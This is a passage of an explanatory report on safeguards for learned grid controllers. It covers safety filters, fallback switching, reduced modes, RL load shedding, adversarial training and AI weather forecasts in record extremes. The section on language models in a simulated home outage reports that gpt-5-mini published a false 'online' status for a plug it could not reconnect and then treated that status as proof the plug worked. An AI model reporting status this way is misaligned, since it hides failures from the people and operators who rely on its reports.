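Safety guarantees in other recent work on robots have similar limits. *SAFTER* (2026) describes a safety filter for a four-legged robot. Its formal guarantee applies to a simplified model of the robot and to obstacles the robot's sensor has measured, but not to moving obstacles missing from the model. According to *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), such guarantees also don't cover abrupt changes larger than the assumed disturbances. Extreme events on a grid are, almost by definition, sudden changes larger than anyone assumed.

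### Flickering between controllers

If the same threshold triggers both the fallback and the return to the learned controller, control can switch back and forth repeatedly. With a threshold of 90 percent, the fallback might bring the line down to 89. The learned controller would then take over, make the same decision as before, and push the line back to 90 a minute later. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and note that it can wear out equipment. In the town, it could make the gas plant ramp up and down all evening.

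The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for leaving and returning. The fallback might take over at 90 percent and give control back only at 80. A minimum dwell time, such as 15 minutes, also prevents quick reversals. Damare and colleagues use a rule that depends on the rate of change. The network gets control back only if

h ≥ mη|ḣ|

where η is the length of a step and ḣ is the rate at which h is changing. In other words, the safety margin must be large enough to last m more steps at the current rate. If the town's line is 6 points below the switching threshold and its loading is changing by 1 point a minute, the margin would last 6 minutes. An operator who wanted 10 would leave the fallback in control.

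Hobbs and colleagues also describe latched designs, in which the fallback keeps control until a separate release condition is met, for example that a person has assessed the problem. A latch seems the better choice for a storm, because whatever caused the switch may last for hours. It reduces performance somewhat while it holds, but that matters little if the fallback is working adequately.

Flicker is more likely in some systems than in others. Jäger and colleagues tried three hysteresis settings on the simulated robot and found no systematic effect, probably because the fallback could recover from a wide range of states around the point of return.

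Even a single switch can disturb the system. If the learned controller has the gas plant at 40 MW and the fallback calls for 25 MW, switching immediately cuts the town's supply by 15 MW. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes a weighted mix of the two controllers' outputs to avoid sudden transitions. Jäger and colleagues are sceptical of mixing, because the two outputs can cancel each other and the combination is hard to prove safe. If one controller calls for 10 MW more from the battery and the other for 10 MW less, an equal mix leaves the battery's output unchanged, even though both called for a change. A ramp that always ends with the fallback in full control avoids the worst of these problems, but the decision module has to allow time for it.

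### Checking one action at a time

A safety filter applies the same kind of test to individual actions. It replaces any action that fails but leaves the learned controller in place to propose the next one.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one on Grid2Op, the software behind the power-network competitions. For each action a that the learned controller proposes in state s, the filter simulates the grid one step ahead and accepts the action only if

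max over ℓ of ρ_ℓ(f(s, a)) ≤ ρ_max

where f gives the predicted next state, ρ_ℓ is the loading of line ℓ as a share of its limit, and ρ_max is usually 1. If the action fails, the filter looks through a short list of actions and picks the safe one that changes the fewest controls compared with the proposal.

The main text uses that method, but the appendix describes a cruder one, in which the filter replaces every rejected action with doing nothing. In this version, ρ_max is 0.98, and the learned controller can only disconnect a single line or do nothing.

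In the example town, suppose each line carries 60 MW and the learned controller proposes disconnecting one of them. The simulation shows that this would load the other line to 120 percent of its capacity, so the filter rejects the action and both lines stay in service. A filter is most useful in cases like this. But if a storm has already taken out one line, the other is at 120 percent even if the controller does nothing. The filter then has no safe action to choose unless its list of options includes cutting off 20 MW of customers.

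Malik's results show both sides of this. Each run lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Rejections per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small grid, ordinary conditions | Learned, no filter | 164.3 | 0.92 | not given |
| | Learned, with filter | 187.6 | 0.89 | not given |
| | Random actions, with filter | 102.1 | 0.96 | not given |
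| Small grid, line outage | Learned, no filter | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Learned, with filter | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Two-layer, with filter | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large unseen grid | Learned, no filter | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Filter without the two-layer design | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Two-layer, no filter | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Two-layer, with filter | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

In ordinary conditions, the filter added about 23 steps. Random actions with the filter did worse than the learned controller without it, so the filter did not make up for a bad controller. A filter can block harmful actions, but another component has to propose useful ones.

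In the outage test, the closest to an extreme event, the filter tripled survival. But the average peak loading was 1.14, well above the limit the filter was supposed to enforce, probably because the outage itself overloaded the lines and rejecting actions could not relieve them. So safety did not always hold in this test, although Malik calls it a "runtime invariant" under this design, meaning something that always holds while the system runs.

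The two-layer controller, in which the learned part picks broad moves and a separate layer carries them out, survived every step of the outage test. The filter rejected only one action in every four runs, so it can hardly explain the result. Better decisions by the learned part seem to be the main reason. Malik does not report an outage result for the two-layer controller without the filter, which would have settled the question.

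The results on the large unseen grid provide little evidence about which version survives longer, because all of them lasted the full 200 steps, including the plain learned controller with no filter. The filter lowered the two-layer controller's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87, but the plain controller peaked at only 0.88 without one. On another unseen grid, the full system lasted 190.2 steps on average, but there was no unfiltered controller to compare it with.

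The evidence is also thin. Malik averaged the ordinary test over 30 runs and the outage test over 20, but does not report how much the runs varied. At the five-minute steps usual in these benchmarks, 200 steps cover less than 17 hours. All the tests were run in simulation, with the full state of the grid visible. Malik acknowledges that the filter checks only one step ahead, so it can allow an action that causes an overload two steps later.

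The filter's formal test also covers only thermal limits. In the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, voltage rose too high and generators disconnected one after another, so a filter that checks only line loading could have missed the danger. Engineers could add voltage limits, but the filter would need a model that predicts voltage well in unusual conditions, which is harder than predicting line loading.

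*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned control for machines, lists what a filter needs besides a correct calculation: fresh estimates of the system's state, corrective actions that are possible, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. A storm could leave the town's filter without all three. A frozen voltage reading would give it the wrong starting point, the list would contain no action that helps, and the simulation may find no solution for a grid close to collapse.

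A filter that uses the same simulator as the learned controller shares the weakness of the competition alarms, because it will approve any mistake that comes from the simulator. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly argues for keeping safeguards separate from the planner.

### Safeguards in service

Google has combined several of these safeguards in its data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a system from Google and its AI company DeepMind that began recommending actions to operators in 2016. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, as Swissgrid's operators later did, so Google let the system control the cooling directly.

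Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud used data from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against safety limits set by the operators. The data centre's control system then checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out, and this second check did not depend on the cloud software being right.

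If the AI broke a safety constraint, the cooling system automatically went to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Operators could exit AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary rules then took over. The eight safeguards also included continuous monitoring and constant communication between the cloud and the site.

Google deliberately limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some of the possible savings. Savings still grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later. This account comes from Google and does not include how often the safeguards had to act. In their 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners ask owners of industrial systems to adopt a similar arrangement.

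Switching controllers is easier in a cooling system, which has a neutral state to go to, than in a fighter aircraft, which does not. Even so, an automatic system called Auto GCAS rescued a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues classify it as a Simplex design in which the pilot is the controller that nobody can verify.

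Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They wanted it to act only when a pilot who was paying attention would already have pulled up. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Grid operators may well do the same if a fallback takes over at 70 percent loading on a quiet afternoon, so a very cautious threshold can end up giving no protection.

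### When the fallback is outside its own range

Auto GCAS also must not act in some conditions, including when the aircraft is flying too slowly or a subsystem it depends on has failed. In those cases, the pilot is still there to fly the aircraft. A grid's fallback controller may face similar conditions with nobody ready to take over, and an extreme event makes subsystem failures much more likely.

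Conditions can also exceed a simple controller's limits for other reasons. The town's fallback relieves the lines by raising the gas plant's output. If the town is cut off from the grid with 50 MW of generation for 60 MW of demand, the plant is already running at full power and the rule can do nothing more. Similarly, Damare and colleagues had to compute a separate barrier certificate for each of three microgrid layouts, and assumed that the battery would not switch between charging and discharging during a run. If a storm produced a fourth layout, droop control might still work, but none of the certificates would cover it.

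One reply is to have several fallbacks for different conditions, though each extra one adds another switch between controllers to verify. Jäger and colleagues gave their robot two fallbacks, one that could recover from a wider range of positions and one that drove faster. In simulation, the pair let the main controller run closer to the limit than either did alone. But on the physical robot, both set-ups that failed with ten steps of prediction used the pair, and the failures occurred when the faster fallback took control during a recovery.

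Another reply is to train the fallback too, so that it covers more conditions than an engineer could write rules for. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) do this in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, and use held-out data to determine how far to trust the result. Their guarantee is statistical and requires conditions in service to resemble those in the data. That may be a reasonable requirement for a robot, but a grid in a record storm faces conditions unlike those in the data, which is the problem the fallback was supposed to solve.

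A simple controller's advantage is that engineers can say in advance where its guarantee ends. Beyond that point, a verified fallback is not necessarily better than a learned controller. When Damare and colleagues disconnected the diesel generator and the battery partway through a run, the neural network had no guarantee of keeping the voltage within its target range, but it did so in all the tests they report.

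## The case for keeping the learned controller running in a reduced mode

The neural network's performance in Damare and colleagues' damaged microgrid suggests another design, in which the learned controller stays on in an emergency but has less freedom to act.

### Why withdrawing can do harm

Some events happen too fast for people to respond in time. In September 2011, a blackout in the US Southwest hit about 2.7 million customers within 11 minutes. *AI Ups Response Time when the Grid Goes Down* (2019), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes how operators in such an emergency have to look through a notebook or spreadsheet for the prepared scenario closest to what is happening, then apply its instructions. Huang, who led the laboratory's early work on learned grid control, notes in *Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control*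 (2023) that some events in the 2011 blackout came less than five seconds apart. The final collapse in Spain and Portugal in 2025 took only seconds.

A simple fallback controller is fast enough, but switching to it gives up capability when the grid has little to spare. For example, the relays that cut off customers when voltage falls each measure only their own substation, so several may cut load when one cut would have been enough. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a fault after which the relays cut 120 MW at one substation. A learned controller cut nothing there, and the voltage still recovered faster.

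The transfer also disturbs the grid. The wider grid can easily cover a sudden drop of 15 MW when one town switches to its fallback. But a storm may cross 40 towns with similar controllers and thresholds, and if they all switch in the same minute, the grid loses 600 MW.

These arguments assume that the learned controller still does more good than harm. Behr (2021), in *Wanted*, reported that researchers at RTE and the US Electric Power Research Institute expected grids to outgrow what human operators could manage, but also acknowledged that learned systems fail in some emergencies that people could probably solve. A reduced mode is meant to keep most of the controller's usefulness while limiting the damage from such a failure.

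### Four modes

Engineers already use the parts of this design separately, though there doesn't seem to be an agreed list of modes. One version has four modes, and the controller steps down through them as conditions get worse.

| Mode | What triggers it | What the grid gives up | What the mode protects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full optimisation | Conditions resemble the training data | Nothing | Low cost and little wear, within the N-1 rule |
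| Wider safety margins | Forecast errors grow, or the weather nears the edge of the training data | Some of the savings | Room for surprises |
| Holding the last safe settings | Measurements conflict, or actions stop having their usual effect | Response to changing demand | Equipment and customers, from commands based on bad data |
| Local control only | The data link fails, or the grid splits | Coordination between sites | Voltage and frequency for the customers still connected |

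Suppose the town draws 110 MW on a windy evening. It has a 50 MW gas plant and a battery that can supply 10 MW, and imported power is cheaper than gas. In full optimisation, the controller imports 98 MW and takes 12 MW from the gas plant. This just meets the N-1 rule, because either line could carry 98 MW alone.

A storm then arrives earlier than expected. Demand forecasts that are usually within 2 MW start missing by 10 MW, so the controller widens its margins by lowering its import limit to 80 MW and raising the gas plant's output to 30 MW. If gas costs €50 more per megawatt-hour than imports, the extra 18 MW adds €900 an hour to costs. In return, the town could lose a line and still have room for another 20 MW of demand.

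Soon the reported line flows no longer add up to the town's demand. At least one sensor is wrong, and the controller can't tell which. It leaves the gas plant at 30 MW and sends no new commands. This is safe only for a while. If demand can rise by 2 MW a minute, the time until imports could reach the N-1 limit is

t = (100 − 80) / 2 = 10 minutes

The controller should set that expiry time when the hold begins, using the last reliable figures. Without the wider margins, imports would have been 98 MW and the hold would have been valid for one minute.

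Five minutes later, with demand still near 110 MW, the storm cuts the data link and then both lines. Each device acts on its own measurements. The gas plant can't raise its output fast enough, so the island has 30 MW from gas and 10 MW from the battery. Relays have to cut off 70 MW of customers within seconds to save the rest. If the lines had failed during full optimisation, the relays would have had to cut 88 MW. The island may collapse in either case, because the disturbance is very large for a small system. If it survives, the gas plant can climb to 50 MW and the operators can reconnect another 20 MW of customers.

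Once this design reaches local control, it is hard to distinguish from a switch to a fallback controller. Most of the benefit came from the earlier steps, which left the town better prepared to lose both lines. The drawback is that engineers have more transitions to verify.

Local controllers can use learned policies instead of fixed rules. *Active Distribution Network Voltage Control Strategy Considering the Emergency Faults* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were trained with information from the whole network but each act only on measurements from their own area.

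### Learning to shed load

Load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to keep the power on for the rest, is a good example of how a learned emergency controller works. Huang and colleagues' controller deals with a problem that occurs when many air conditioners are running. A short circuit briefly lowers the voltage and stalls the air conditioners' motors, which then keep the voltage low for several seconds after the short circuit ends. Cutting some of the load lets the voltage recover.

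The researchers used a simulated grid with 39 nodes, where the controller could cut load at three substations. Every tenth of a second, it received 11 numbers giving the voltages around those substations and the share of load still connected at each, along with the previous nine sets of readings, which showed whether a voltage was rising or falling. At each substation it could do nothing or cut 20 percent of the original load, which gave it eight possible actions.

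After each action it received a reward r:

r = −1000 if any voltage is below 0.95 more than 4 seconds after the fault ends

r = 260 ΣΔV − 150 ΣΔP − 3u otherwise

Voltages are fractions of the normal value. ΔV is zero if a voltage meets the required level and negative if it falls short. The required level rises in steps from 0.7 to 0.95, which applies from 1.5 seconds after the fault. ΔP is the load the controller has just cut, and u penalises pointless commands, such as cutting load at a substation that has none left.

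One second after a fault, the required voltage is 0.9. A voltage of 0.85 adds a penalty of 260 × 0.05 = 13 points at every step, or 130 points a second. If the formula counts power in units of 100 MW, as grid models usually do, cutting 40 MW adds a one-time penalty of 60 points. The cut is worth making if it restores the voltage to the required level about half a second sooner.

Huang and colleagues tuned these weights by hand, using their knowledge of the problem and some trial and error. The formula counts all megawatts equally, whether they supply a hospital or a swimming pool. It also gives no credit for voltage above the required level, so training does not reward the controller for leaving a margin.

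A neural network learned to estimate the total future reward of each of the eight actions. It tried random actions at first, then relied increasingly on its estimates. The 1.2 million training steps took 21 hours and included faults at only three places. The researchers then tested it on 960 scenarios, with faults at 30 places and demand between 80 and 120 percent of normal. In 462 of them, the grid needed load shedding.

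The controller was compared with relays and with model-predictive control, which uses a model of the grid to calculate the best actions as the event unfolds.

| Compared with | Scenarios | Learned controller scored higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relays | 462 | 92% |
| Model-predictive control, accurate model | 229 | 57% |
| Model-predictive control, 10 percent error in motor parameters | 233 | 91% |

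Model-predictive control took an average of 24 seconds of computing for an 8-second emergency, which is too slow to use in practice. The learned controller took 0.13 seconds.

The scores somewhat overstate the learned controller's advantage, because they use the reward it was trained to maximise, which the relays were not designed for. It also failed to beat the relays in 36 scenarios, which is a lot for a system of last resort. The tests went beyond the training scenarios but used the same simulator, and a 10 percent error in two parameters is mild compared with the disruption a storm causes.

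In a 2019 article, PNNL reported a benefit of 20 to 65 percent fewer affected customers and a 16 percent shorter recovery "in a test environment". These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the same researchers soon moved to much larger grids.

### From a test grid to HADREC

The follow-up project, HADREC, ran from 2019 to 2022 with Google, the software company V&R Energy and the western US utility PacifiCorp. According to Huang, its controller for a synthetic model of the Texas grid took 726 voltages as input and could cut load at 258 substations. It trained on 14,000 scenarios in which every fault lasted 0.1 seconds. The 56,000 test scenarios had faults at twice as many places, some lasting 0.4 seconds. The controller scored higher than the relays in 99.7 percent of the test scenarios, all but roughly 170, and cut 26 percent less load on average.

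The team also simulated emergencies using snapshots of PacifiCorp's real grid. In one case, the conventional protection disconnected eight generators totaling 1,000 MW, while HADREC disconnected one 300 MW generator. The project's final report, PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), gives a 70 percent improvement in disconnected generation as a main result, but the figure seems to come from this single case.

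The HADREC team took this approach furthest, but still gave the learned controller a fallback. They built a hybrid that switches between learned and rule-based control, depending on which should be more reliable in the current conditions. They tested it on the Texas model with 110 grid conditions and 20 extreme faults, and PNNL reports that it met the project's targets.

The project released its code, but its final report lists no follow-on funding. In 2026, Malik still described the use of such controllers on real grids as limited. Research has continued on smaller networks. For example, *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) combines load shedding with changes to the network layout that can reroute power to some customers.

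### Adapting to an unfamiliar grid

A controller that can adjust to new conditions has a better claim to stay on. Huang describes a version of the load-shedding controller that does this by choosing its action as

a = π_θ(s, c)

where s is the current measurements, θ is the weights of the neural network, and c is a short list of numbers describing the kind of grid it faces. In training, the controller practises on many versions of the grid and learns to behave differently for different values of c. When conditions change, the software searches for the c that works best and leaves θ alone. In the town, c might come to reflect how much of the demand is air conditioning.

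On a simulated 300-node grid, a learned controller took 11.6 hours to train and 5.3 minutes to adapt to a new condition. Once adapted, it needed 0.7 seconds of computing to handle an emergency, compared with 63.3 seconds for model-predictive control.

This version largely avoids experimenting on a grid people depend on, because it searches in a simulator set up with the latest forecast of the grid's condition. That makes it better suited to preparing for an emergency than responding to one. Adapting after the 2011 blackout had begun would have taken nearly half of the 11 minutes. And if the storm takes out a line that the forecast assumed would stay in service, the controller starts with a value of c chosen for the wrong conditions.

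An and colleagues' method is closer to learning during the event, since their agents fine-tune on limited data from the new fault. The agents reached high rewards after 15 rounds of adaptation in all 50 test scenarios. The experiment used solar data at three-minute intervals. At that pace on a live network, 15 rounds would take at least 45 minutes, even if each round needed only one new measurement, and partly adapted agents would be in control throughout. The rounds could run in a simulator instead, but someone would first have to model the damaged network. An and colleagues leave safety constraints to future work.

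Operators can also improve the controller's inputs without changing its decision rule. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) corrects noisy load readings before the controller uses them. In simulation, a grid controlled by a simple rule survived substantially longer with the corrected readings. The paper also applies the idea to a learned controller that can no longer change and faces more load uncertainty than it did in training. In an emergency, correcting the inputs seems safer than letting the controller keep learning, because a bad correction disappears with the next good reading, while a bad update may stay in the controller.

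In the four-mode design, the controller should probably adapt in the mode with wider margins. It should stop adapting in the mode where it holds its settings, since a controller that learns from a broken sensor will learn the wrong thing.

### Training against an adversary

Training can also expose controllers to more unfamiliar events before they go into service, but random scenarios are not a good way to do this. If a dangerous combination of faults occurs once in 100,000 random runs, there is about a 90 percent chance that 10,000 training runs will not include it.

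Fischer, Memmen and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Resilience Learning*, proposed training a second agent to look for such combinations. This agent, the attacker, shares a simulated grid with a defender. The attacker earns rewards when the grid's performance worsens, and the defender earns them when it improves or holds steady. When the attacker finds a weakness, the defender loses reward until it learns a countermeasure, and the attacker then has to find another weakness.

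In the town, an attacker controlling the factory might discover that starting 5 MW of motors does the most damage when the town is running as an island with an empty battery. A factory manager who knows nothing about the battery could do the same, so the attacker doesn't have to represent a saboteur. *Analyzing Power Grid, ICT, and Market Without Domain Knowledge* (2020) does not distinguish between causes and gives the agents no engineering knowledge. One of its examples has five attacking agents: three control grid equipment, one has access to the communications network, and one bids in the electricity market.

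Veith and colleagues have also applied the method to voltage control, giving the operator and attacker opposite rewards. According to the 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this kind of training reduces the bias that comes from the limited range of situations a single agent explores.

The strength of the attack used in training seems to matter a lot. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) trained controllers against two attacks that falsify measurements. The weaker attack shifts the readings in one step, in the direction that does the most harm, while the stronger one searches for the worst readings in many small steps. The controller trained on the weaker attack could not cope with the stronger one. The controller trained on the stronger attack dealt with voltage violations under both, but it switched equipment about 40 percent more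 often when facing the attack it had not trained on. The extra switching wears out equipment, which would be hard to justify every day but is a minor drawback in an emergency.

An adversary can exploit only what the simulator contains. If the simulator omits geomagnetically induced currents, the attacker can't use them, so the defender will never learn to handle them.

### Language models in an outage

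Language models are newer candidates for this work. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, tested nine in a simulated home during a power cut, a small version of the problem. The models had to charge an electric car before the outage, use its battery to run essential devices during it, and restore everything afterwards. Their instructions followed a grid operator's routine of finding the faults, isolating them and restoring critical equipment first.

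Each model got four hours' warning, one hour's or none. There were 15 variations of each case and two sets of instructions, for a total of 810 runs. An automatic method wrote the second set of instructions, using the models' results in practice homes. The table gives averages for four of the models, with the average for the original instructions first in each pair.

| Model | Faults fixed | Essential demand met | Car battery left |
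| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 96%, 94% | 93%, 77% | 15%, 20% |
| qwen3.8-27b | 94%, 94% | 84%, 62% | 20%, 28% |
| gpt-5-mini | 81%, 89% | 96%, 85% | 16%, 20% |
| gpt-5-nano | 20%, 13% | 93%, 89% | 6%, 8% |

The family needed a 30 percent charge in the car battery to evacuate. The new instructions moved the models closer to that target, but mostly by supplying less power to essential devices, and no model reached 30 percent on average. A grid operator could make the same mistake by improving performance on one goal without checking the effect on the others.

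Some of the individual errors matter more than the averages. With the new instructions, DeepSeek's model correctly avoided charging the car while the car was powering the home, but it kept applying that rule after the power returned. A four-mode controller that made this error would fail to step back up to a fuller mode. Another model switched off a fridge marked as critical. When gpt-5-mini could not reconnect a TV plug, it published an "online" status for the plug itself, then treated that status as proof that the plug was working. A grid controller that did this could hide a dead sensor from everyone else.

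Seven of the nine models are open and can run in the home when the internet is down, and the other two are smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, so stronger models may well do better. *RestoreBench* (2026) tests seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 46 snapshots of a simulated grid. In each snapshot, the power-flow calculation finds no solution until the model corrects something. Some attempts failed because the model proposed invalid actions, and others because it ran out of time. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) gives its model a more limited task. When a utility shuts off lines for safety, the model suggests further switching actions, which conventional grid software can check before anyone uses them.

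### Errors in the simulator and missing guarantees

All of the grid results above come from simulations, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model always differs from the real system. If a simulator leaves out the settings that make generators disconnect when voltage is too high, a controller trained in it will act as if those generators will stay connected. Adding noise or changing a few parameters won't help, because the mechanism itself is missing.

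One reply is that the alternatives have the same problem. Huang and colleagues point out that engineers set today's emergency controls in advance, from offline studies of a few typical scenarios. The relay settings and the instructions in operators' notebooks will also be wrong if those studies leave out the generators' settings. This is a good reason not to hold learned controllers to a standard that nothing else meets. But an engineer who learns of the missing generator settings can check whether a fixed rule depends on them by reading it, which is much harder with a neural network.

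The other objection is that nothing guarantees a learned controller's behaviour outside its training. Malik notes that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, which is an average. Suppose a controller saves €1,000 a day and causes a €5 million blackout once in 20 years. Over that time it saves €7.3 million, more than the blackout costs, so its expected reward is higher than that of a controller that saves nothing and causes no blackout.

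Researchers have tried to build limits into the training. PNNL's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* (2020) adds a barrier function, similar to the certificates used in switching designs. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) trains a neural network to keep the frequency above 59.5 Hz. After a sudden power imbalance of 0.75 MW, the simulated frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the network and stayed just above the limit with it. The paper presents staying this close to the limit as a sign of efficiency, since the network used no more power than it needed. It would also leave almost no margin for a disturbance larger than the designers assumed.

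Reduced modes limit what the controller can do even if its decisions are bad. A safety filter can enforce wider margins, and a controller that is holding its settings sends no commands. But these limits apply only once something triggers them. When a town is cut off from the main grid on a mild day, a battery controller trained on the connected grid may still get normal readings. Unless it receives a separate signal that the lines are open, it will stay in full optimisation.

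## How learned forecasts behave in record weather, demand shocks and geomagnetic storms

All the designs so far rely on predictions, so their performance in a record storm depends on how those predictions fail and how badly.

Suppose the example town's demand model learned from years in which demand never passed 95 MW. It is usually wrong by about 2 MW. Tomorrow demand will reach 105 MW, which is over the town's N-1 limit of 100 MW. The forecast could fail in three ways:

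- The error grows smoothly. The model forecasts 101 or 109 MW, and a somewhat wider safety margin covers the difference.
- The forecast stops near the training maximum, at about 96 MW. It is always too low, and the error grows with the size of the event.
- The forecast is confident nonsense, such as 70 MW, plus or minus 3. No reasonable margin would cover that.

If the cap is completely rigid, the error is

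error = y − M

where y is the actual value and M is the highest value in the training data. Every extra megawatt of demand then adds a megawatt of error. An operator could correct for this only by knowing in advance how far demand would exceed the record.

The best evidence on how learned forecasts behave in extreme events comes from weather forecasting, where researchers have decades of global data and several competing models. Weather forecasts also matter directly to grids, because errors in a temperature forecast carry over into any demand forecast that uses it.

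### Training without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model from NVIDIA, so that such storms would be new to it. FourCastNet predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to forecast the next six. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

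The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues prepared five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015:

- the full set
- a set without any sample in which tropical pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removes roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above
- a set of the same size that keeps the strong cyclones and loses other samples at random
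- a set without strong cyclones in the western Pacific only
- a set without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only

They trained five models on each version, starting from different random weights, for 25 models in all. They tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

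Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, is a typical case. Models trained on the full set or the randomly thinned one forecast this about a day late, and almost all their forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa. The models trained without strong cyclones all forecast that Lee would weaken at first, and they never forecast a pressure below 980 hPa. ERA5 puts the real minimum at about 960 hPa, according to a shorter account by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues. Anyone relying on the models trained without strong cyclones would have prepared for a much weaker storm, with no sign in the forecast that it was wrong.

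Some forecasts began when a cyclone was already stronger than any in the reduced training set. The models then weakened it towards the range they had learned. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

The reduced models did about as well as the full ones on ordinary global weather, so a utility choosing between them by the usual benchmark scores would have had no reason to prefer either.

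The models trained without strong tropical cyclones in only one ocean did much better there than those trained without them anywhere. Strong storms outside the tropics were less useful. Every training set included them, and their pressures were as low as a Category 5 cyclone's, but the relationship between pressure and wind is different in those storms. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model could learn from similar storms elsewhere, but not from weaker storms.

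A storm in the Dubai area in April 2024 fits this explanation. It dropped 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, when the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm. The training data included storms of the same kind with as much rain or more elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues did not retrain these models from scratch without those storms, so this evidence is less direct than the cyclone experiment.

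A local record may therefore be well within the range of a global model's training data. A 41 °C day would be new to the example town, but other cities have had many. A demand model trained only on the town's own history can't use those cities' data.

### AI and physics on record-breaking days

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published a much broader test in April 2026, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected about 249,000 heat, cold and wind records from 2020, counting each grid point and time separately. A record was a value outside the 1979 to 2017 range for that place and calendar month. They compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model.

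Most of the AI models were better than HRES on average weather, but HRES was better on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap. The AI models also tended to err on the same events, so a grid company that ran three of them as a cross-check would get less protection than it might expect.

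The apparent cap may have another explanation. Developers usually train such models to minimise the squared error, which rewards them for forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 39 °C and tomorrow will be either 35 °C or 41 °C, with equal probability. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38 °C, so even a model that has learned the odds exactly will forecast a temperature below the record, despite a 50% chance of breaking it. HRES calculates one possible outcome, so it can forecast 41 °C, but it will sometimes do so on a day that reaches only 35 °C.

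A test restricted to days when records fell ignores those false alarms. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this and also tested the cases in which the forecast exceeded the record, where HRES still did better. But Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, with the same Zhang as a co-author, found that the ranking depends heavily on the score. Their results for 2022 imply these counts for every 100 heat records that occurred, rounded and averaged over forecasts from one to ten days ahead:

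| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES (physics) | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

HRES, the physics model, misses 26 fewer records than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. For a grid, a false alarm may mean running gas plants unnecessarily for an evening, while a miss may mean cutting off customers. In that case, HRES would be better by a wide margin.

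By contrast, one of the study's scores penalizes false alarms more heavily than missed records. If the record is 36 °C, a forecast of 35 on a day that reaches 37 gets a penalty of 1, while a forecast of 37 on a day that reaches 35 gets 3. The AI models do well on this score, especially at longer lead times. Biegert and colleagues warn that it may not suit users for whom a miss is the worse error.

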